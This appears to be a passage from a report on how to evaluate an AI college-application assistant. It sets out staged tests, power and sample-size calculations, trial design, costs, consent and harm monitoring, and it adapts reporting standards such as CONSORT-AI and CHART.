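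| Stage | Dates | Who takes part | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | January–March 2027 | Nobody; 300 high-stakes questions | No wrong answers |
| User study | April–June 2027 | 350 students about to apply | Clearly fewer students make a serious error than with their usual tools |
| Pilot | August 2027–January 2028 | 300 students at four schools | At least half of those offered the assistant use it on a real application, and the evaluator can trace nearly everyone |
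| Randomised trial | August 2028–December 2030 | 8,000 students at 80 schools | A clear rise in the primary outcome, with harms below an agreed limit |
| Long follow-up | Until late 2035 | The same 8,000 students | No sign that the early gain has cost students degrees |

### The three early stages

The 300 questions cover facts where a mistake could cause an application to fail, such as deadlines, required documents and fee waivers. An assistant that gets 1% of them wrong would have only a 5% chance of answering 300 in a row correctly (0.99³⁰⁰), so 300 correct answers are good evidence that its error rate is below 1%. If the assistant makes a mistake, the developer should fix it and try 300 new questions. The developer should also report the number of attempts, because a poor assistant will eventually pass by luck. Even at a 1% error rate, a student who relies on 20 such answers has an 18%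 chance of receiving at least one wrong answer.

In the user study, every student fills in the same form for an invented applicant, working from a folder of documents. Half of them, chosen at random, use the assistant, and the rest use their usual tools. If half of the students using their usual tools make no serious error, 175 students in each group are enough to detect an improvement of 15 percentage points. A separate exercise at the end includes some deliberately wrong suggestions to test whether students notice them.

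The pilot offers the assistant to 150 students and follows another 150 who aren't offered it. It tests whether students use the assistant, whether parents sign the consent forms, and whether the control group gets hold of the assistant anyway. The groups are too small to show whether the assistant works, because any difference in enrolment has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

Low use is a common problem. *Intelligent Tutoring Increases Workforce Certification Rates by 25%* (2026), from the American Institutes for Research (AIR), reports AIR's randomised study of an automated tutor at Per Scholas, a nonprofit that offers free technology training. The study covered 2,543 learners in 134 classes. Those with access to the tutor were 25% more likely to gain an industry certificate within a month of finishing the course, but no more likely to complete the course. This is a relative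 increase, and AIR gives no rate for the control group, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 25% or from 60% to 75%. Samia Amin of AIR and Tamara Johnson of Per Scholas say in Workshift's *What we got wrong and right about bringing AI into workforce training* that nearly half the learners never used the tutor, mostly because they preferred tools they already knew. A pilot could have revealed this before the main study began.

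### The main trial

In this two-arm trial, one group gets the assistant plus the usual help, and the other gets only the usual help, including any chatbots students find for themselves. This tests whether schools should add the assistant to what they already offer. Testing whether it could replace counsellors would require the four-group design and a non-inferiority margin.

The trial randomises individual students within each school. About 100 students at each school agree to take part, and a lottery selects half of them to be offered the assistant. The primary outcome is whether a student enrols in autumn 2029 at a college with a graduation rate above a set threshold, and enrols again in autumn 2030. The evaluator searches National Student Clearinghouse records in December of both years, then again in 2033 and 2035 to count degrees four and six years after high school. The developer keeps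 the model and its instructions unchanged during the application season, apart from urgent corrections.

Some of these students will compete for the same college places, so the trial measures the gain to those offered the assistant. Measuring the effect on all applicants would require a two-stage design.

### How many students the trial needs

The number of students needed depends on the size of the effect the evaluator wants to detect. If each group has *n* students and a share *p* of them succeed, the difference between the groups' success rates has a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of √(2*p*(1−*p*)/*n*).

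Under a two-sided test at the 5% level, a difference is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the estimate below that line half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power), the true effect *d* has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting *d* equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives:

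*n* per group = 2 × 2.80² × *p*(1−*p*) ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 × *p*(1−*p*) ÷ *d*²

With *p* at 50% and an effect of 8 percentage points, the formula gives 15.7 × 0.25 ÷ 0.08², or about 610 students per group. Because it divides by the square of the effect, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many students.

| Effect of the offer (points) | Students per group | If half as many students use the assistant | If the lottery assigns whole schools |
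|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 610 | 2,500 | 3,600 |
| 3.3 | 3,600 | 14,000 | 21,000 |
| 2 | 9,800 | 39,000 | 58,000 |

Bottom Line's human advisers raised degree completion by about 8 points, and Georgia State's chatbot raised on-time enrolment among committed students by 3.3 points. The third column shows why the pilot has to check how many students use the assistant. If the assistant raises its users' chance of success by 16 points and half of the students offered it use it, the offer raises the overall success rate by 8 points. If only a quarter use it, the effect is 4 points and the trial needs four times as many students.

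The last column is larger because students at the same school tend to have similar results, so each additional student from a school provides less new information. With *m* students per school, the sample has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *ρ* (the intraclass correlation) is the share of the variation in results that lies between schools. The table assumes 100 students per school and a *ρ* of 0.05, which gives a factor of 5.95. Detecting an 8-point effect would then require about 36 schools in each group, and detecting a 2-point effect would require about 580.

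Assigning whole schools prevents students from passing the assistant's advice to classmates in the control group, but it usually requires many more students than assigning individuals and accepting some sharing. If 30% of the control group got the full benefit second-hand, the measured effect would shrink to 70% of the true one. A trial that assigned individuals would then need about twice as many students (1 ÷ 0.7²), still far fewer than the six times as many needed to assign whole schools. Mata and colleagues cite the related study of a course chatbot, which also concluded that assigning individuals was still better with up to 30% sharing. Whole-school assignment makes more sense if counsellors use the assistant with all their students, or if only a few students at each school take part.

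Suppose that 30% of the planned trial's control group would achieve the primary outcome. In the Bottom Line trial, 29% of the control group enrolled at a college with an above-median graduation rate. Detecting a 3-point effect then takes about 3,700 students per group. If the enrolment records miss 5% of enrolled students, the measured effect falls to 2.85 points and the required number rises to about 4,000 per group, or 8,000 in total.

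A 3-point effect from offering the assistant is still a demanding target, because if half of the students offered it use it, those users have to gain 6 points on average. For degrees, with *p* near 50%, the same 8,000 students are enough to detect an effect of about 3.1 points.

### What the evaluation would cost

A rough budget, using invented figures, might be $200,000 for the three early stages, $820,000 for the trial and $80,000 for the follow-up, or $1.1 million in total. Most of the trial's cost would be staff time and payments to schools, since the assistant would cost only $80,000 at $20 per student. The follow-up is cheap because the evaluator searches existing records instead of looking for 8,000 people. Stopping after a failed pilot would save the $900,000 budgeted for the trial and follow-up.

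Whether the evaluation is worth its cost depends on how many people the decision affects. A state planning to offer the assistant to 500,000 students a year would spend $10 million annually, so the evaluation would cost about as much as six weeks of the programme. A single school with 300 students would spend $6,000 a year on the assistant and could not justify its own trial, so it would need evidence from a developer, a foundation or a group of schools.

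### The AIR and Per Scholas study of job-search tools

AIR and Per Scholas are evaluating AI job-search tools in stages. AIR's *Accelerating Careers Through AI* (2026) describes a résumé coach, an interview coach and a tool that assesses how well a résumé matches the skills in a job description. In the first phase, researchers compare five combinations of these tools, with different amounts of staff support. They will then choose one for use across sites. AIR's *Helping People Land Better Jobs Using Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists job readiness, the share of people finding jobs and time to employment among the outcomes for the second phase.

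AIR moved the first report from summer to autumn 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. The final report is due in summer 2028.

The study tests how to get people to use the tools and follows participants until they find work, and both features are worth copying. However, AIR's published plans don't mention random assignment or a comparison group without the tools. If the study has neither, it will be hard to separate the tools' effect from the effect of changes in the technology job market.

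Choosing the best of five combinations can also make the winner look better than it is. Suppose each combination is tested on 100 learners and has the same true job-finding rate of 60%. By chance alone, the highest of the five observed rates would average about 66%. When Per Scholas introduced the winner everywhere, the rate would fall back to 60%, and staff might wrongly blame the wider rollout. Testing the winner against a control group in the second phase would avoid this problem.

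### The argument for a trial

The case for running a randomised trial has five premises:

1. An assistant is worth offering only if applicants end up better off than they would have been without it.
2. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same applicants without it, so evaluators have to estimate this from other people.
3. People who choose to use an assistant differ from those who don't, in ways that affect their results and that evaluators can't fully measure.
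4. A lottery makes the groups alike on average, while other methods have to assume that they are alike after some adjustment.
5. The decision matters enough to justify the cost, and a trial of practical size could detect an effect worth having.

The first two claims are hard to dispute. There is good evidence for the third, since workers who later used Freelancer.com's cover-letter tool were already sending far more bids than other workers before it existed. The fourth is true when the lottery is drawn, but missing data and competition for places can still spoil the comparison later.

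The fifth premise is the weakest. The hypothetical assistant in the earlier cost comparison raised the share of students with a degree by 0.2 percentage points at $20 per student, which made it more cost-effective than Bottom Line. A trial would need about 980,000 students in each group to detect an effect that small. For very cheap tools, a trial can rule out large benefits and large harms, but it can't always show whether the tool is worth its price.

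### Objections to trials

**Models change faster than trials finish.** The students in this plan would use the assistant in 2028, but the main result would arrive at the end of 2030, when the developer would probably have replaced the model several times. Amin and Johnson acknowledge that traditional research timelines don't keep up with AI-driven changes, and say that AIR now adapts its study designs as programmes develop.

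One answer is continuous randomisation, in which a lottery leaves a small share of each year's applicants without the assistant. If 20,000 students sign up each year and the lottery holds back 2,000, comparing them with the other 18,000 gives the same precision as two groups of 3,600. Each year's comparison could then detect an effect of about 3.3 points. Three years of data combined could detect 1.9 points, and comparing the years would show whether newer versions do better. Experiments that fix the accuracy of the assistant's suggestions can help predict how people would respond to a better model, and a surrogate index can give an earlier estimate of the long-term effect.

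The objection is still partly right. If the 2028 assistant turns out to be useless, we can infer little from that about a much more capable assistant in 2031. But developers who skip the trial for this reason will know no more about the new assistant's effect than they did about the old one's.

A good result at one university may not hold at another. A chatbot reduced summer melt at Georgia State but had no detectable effect on enrolment at East Carolina. Running the trial at 80 schools in several states and publishing the results for different kinds of school would help, but comparisons between those kinds would be imprecise because the trial is only just large enough to estimate the average effect.

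It also helps to record why an effect might differ between colleges, such as the late start and already high enrolment at East Carolina, so that other colleges can check whether the same conditions apply to them. An effect found at one site may not hold at another, which is a good reason to repeat a trial elsewhere before relying on it nationally. Results from benchmarks and user studies may not transfer either.

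Withholding the assistant from a control group would be a serious fairness problem if the assistant were known to work. But V-SOURCE, Bob Emploi and the Northridge chatbot all seemed helpful and had no detectable effect on the outcomes that mattered most, so the control group may be missing very little. Its members also keep all their usual help. When an organisation has room for only some applicants, a lottery is arguably fairer than first come, first served, which favours people with time and well-informed parents.

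Software is rarely scarce, though. Giving the assistant to the other 4,000 students would cost only another $80,000, so the evaluator should admit that they are withholding it to learn whether it works. A waiting list would not help these students much, since their deadlines would have passed, but the evaluator could promise each school free access for later classes if the trial went well. If schools still refuse to withhold the assistant, the evaluator can give it to everyone and use the lottery to choose who gets extra encouragement to use it.

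The objection holds when staff know that someone needs help. If they learn that a student in either group is about to miss a deadline, they should tell the student, even though this may slightly reduce the measured effect. Similarly, in a public benefits trial, a hungry household should not have to wait for help that a caseworker could give that day.

Cheaper designs are good enough for some questions. Per Scholas and CareerVillage, which makes an AI career coach, ran two pilots with more than 300 learners to compare making the coach optional with building it into weekly classes. When it was built into classes, 92% of learners used the coach and 89% of cybersecurity learners gained a certificate. This is useful evidence that putting a tool into the timetable gets people to use it. It is much weaker evidence about certificates, because Per Scholas's announcement gives no certificate rate for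 learners whose use was optional and does not say how learners came to be in each group. Per Scholas also acknowledges that the effect on long-term employment needs more research.

An evaluator can sometimes measure effects on outcomes without a lottery. If a state offered the assistant only to families below an income limit, an evaluator could compare students just below the limit with students just above it (a regression discontinuity design). This design needs more students than a lottery for the same precision and estimates the effect only for families near the limit. Since a lottery that uses existing enrolment records can be fairly cheap, it is usually the better choice when the organisation can run one.

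### Consent, privacy and harm

Most of the students in this plan would be 16 or 17 when they joined. An independent ethics board should review the plan, and the evaluator should get agreement from each student and a parent before the lottery. American schools generally need a parent's written consent to release a student's identifiable records, although federal law makes exceptions, including for some studies done on a school's behalf. The right to consent passes to the student at 18 or on starting college. The ethics board should decide at the start whether students have to consent again at 18. Some won't reply to a second request, and the trial could lose more students from one group than the other.

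The evaluator should ask for separate consent to use the assistant, store conversations and look up later records. Otherwise, a student who dislikes the assistant might withdraw from all three, and the evaluator would lose the results of the people it helped least. Liu and colleagues gave EZCollegeApp a long-term memory for a student's preferences, stable facts and unfinished tasks. Students should be able to delete this kind of memory without leaving the trial.

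Benefits records need at least as much care, because they can reveal income, disability and immigration status. American law limits what agencies may do with information from food benefit applications, so an evaluator would normally need both the household's written consent and an agreement with the agency. Refusing consent must not affect the household's claim, and the caseworker should tell the household so.

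A harm log records missed deadlines, false statements, withdrawn offers and privacy breaches, with the likely cause of each. The evaluator should search for harms equally thoroughly in both groups. Suppose 40 students with the assistant miss a deadline, 12 of them because it gave the wrong date, while 60 students in the control group miss one. A log covering only the assistant's users would include the 12 deadlines missed because of the assistant, but would not show that it had prevented about 20 missed deadlines overall. The developer should still fix the fault that caused the wrong dates.

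Stopping rules set out in advance what would end the trial or suspend part of it. One sensible set would be:

- If the assistant gives anyone a wrong deadline, the developer turns off answers about that college within a day and contacts everyone who saw the error.
- If serious harms are more than 1 percentage point higher with the assistant, an independent committee decides whether to withdraw it.
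- Good early results do not end the trial, because the main outcome comes two years later.

The committee has to correct for checking the data repeatedly. If it looks at the data five times and uses the usual 5% test each time, it has about a 14% chance of finding a "significant" difference when there is none. It can use a stricter test at each check and still investigate any single serious case immediately.

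False statements are a special problem because they appear under the student's name. After the main deadlines, the evaluator should check 400 submitted applications from each group against the students' own documents. If about 5% contain a false statement, this sample would be large enough to estimate the difference between the groups to within about 3 percentage points. Reviewers should not know which group a student was in.

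If reviewers find a false statement, they should tell the student and explain how to send the college a correction. The consent form must state whether the reviewers will also tell anyone else, since a student who fears being reported may refuse to share documents. Students shouldn't be blamed for a claim the assistant added, so the evaluator should offer a letter explaining the error.

### Reporting standards to adapt

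Medicine has the most developed standards for reporting studies of AI, and education has detailed rules for judging whether a trial is sound. An evaluator could combine the two, although neither was written for application assistants.

| Standard | Intended for | What to borrow | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHART | Tests of chatbots' health advice | Exact model, questions, dates and full answers | Randomised trials and following people over time |
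| DECIDE-AI | Early use of AI decision support with patients | Intended users, safety and how people work with the tool | Large trials of its effect |
| CONSORT-AI | Reports of randomised trials of AI in health | Version, inputs, role of the user, analysis of errors | Systems that keep learning during use |
| What Works Clearinghouse | Judging education studies | Missing data, similarity of groups, assignment of whole schools | Details specific to AI |

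Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, set out CHART's 12 items and 39 subitems. They had reviewed 137 studies and found that fewer than 40% reported basic facts such as the date of the test or the number of chat sessions. CHART suits the internal tests in this plan, but a test of answers that follows it is still not evidence about people. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, which used CHART, states that its findings should not be taken as evidence of patient outcomes.

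The DECIDE-AI reporting guideline fits the pilot. Vasey (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, argues that AI systems need stepwise evaluation because their value depends on how people use them. The checklist has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones (*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*). *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released* reports that the experts had mixed opinions on changing a system during its evaluation, because this can make the results harder to interpret. In this plan, the developer can change the system freely during the pilot, but not during the trial's application season.

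CONSORT-AI is the closest match for reporting the trial itself. It adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). Researchers must state which version of the system they tested, whether it changed during the trial and why. They must also explain how they handled poor or missing input, such as a badly scanned transcript for an application assistant, and either analyse the system's errors or justify not doing so.

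Trial reports sometimes omit the most important details. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 trials and found that the typical trial met 90% of the CONSORT-AI items. But trials often left out the version of the algorithm, details of access to the system and a reference to the study protocol. Without the version, a reader can't tell whether the product on sale is the one the researchers tested.

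The What Works Clearinghouse, run by the US Department of Education, reviews studies of education programmes. Its handbook (What Works Clearinghouse, 2022) sets rules for missing data, for differences between groups at the start, and for students who join a school after the lottery. The Clearinghouse's future role is uncertain. It completed 271 new reviews between October 2025 and 5 February 2026, according to IES's *Updated Study Review Protocol and new study reviews available* (2026). Later in February, the U.S. Department of Education (2026) published a recommendation to narrow the Clearinghouse's work to practice guides and tools, but did not commit to adopting it, according to Chalkbeat's *U.S. Department of Education releases vision for reshaping federal research* (2026). Evaluators can use the handbook's rules whether or not the Clearinghouse reviews their study.

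### A minimum set of measures

None of these standards would make two application assistants easy to compare, because each leaves evaluators free to choose their own outcomes. A short list of common measures would help:

| Measure | What to report |
|---|---|
| Product tested | Model, instructions and dates, with every change |
| Serious errors | Wrong answers to high-stakes questions, the number asked, and refusals |
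| Citation support | Share of high-stakes claims that a current, official source fully supports |
| Results with real users | Share who complete a set task correctly, with the assistant and with their usual tools |
| Use | Share of those offered the assistant who use it, and what the control group uses |
| Main outcome | Rate in each group, the difference in percentage points, and the 95% interval |
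| Missing results | Share of each group whose outcome is unknown |
| Harms | False statements, missed deadlines and other serious harms in each group |
| Fairness | Use, outcomes and harms by income group |
| Cost | Cost per person offered the assistant, including staff time |

The main outcome would differ between colleges, jobs and benefits, but all evaluators in the same field should use the same one. Developers who have not run a trial should leave the rows for trial results blank instead of reporting fill rates or satisfaction scores there.

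Separate trials can't reliably rank two assistants, even if they use identical measures. One assistant might raise enrolment by 4 points at schools with hardly any counselling, and another by 2 points at schools where most students already get good advice. The second could still be the better assistant. To find out, an evaluator would have to assign students at the same schools to one assistant or the other, and give a third group the usual help.
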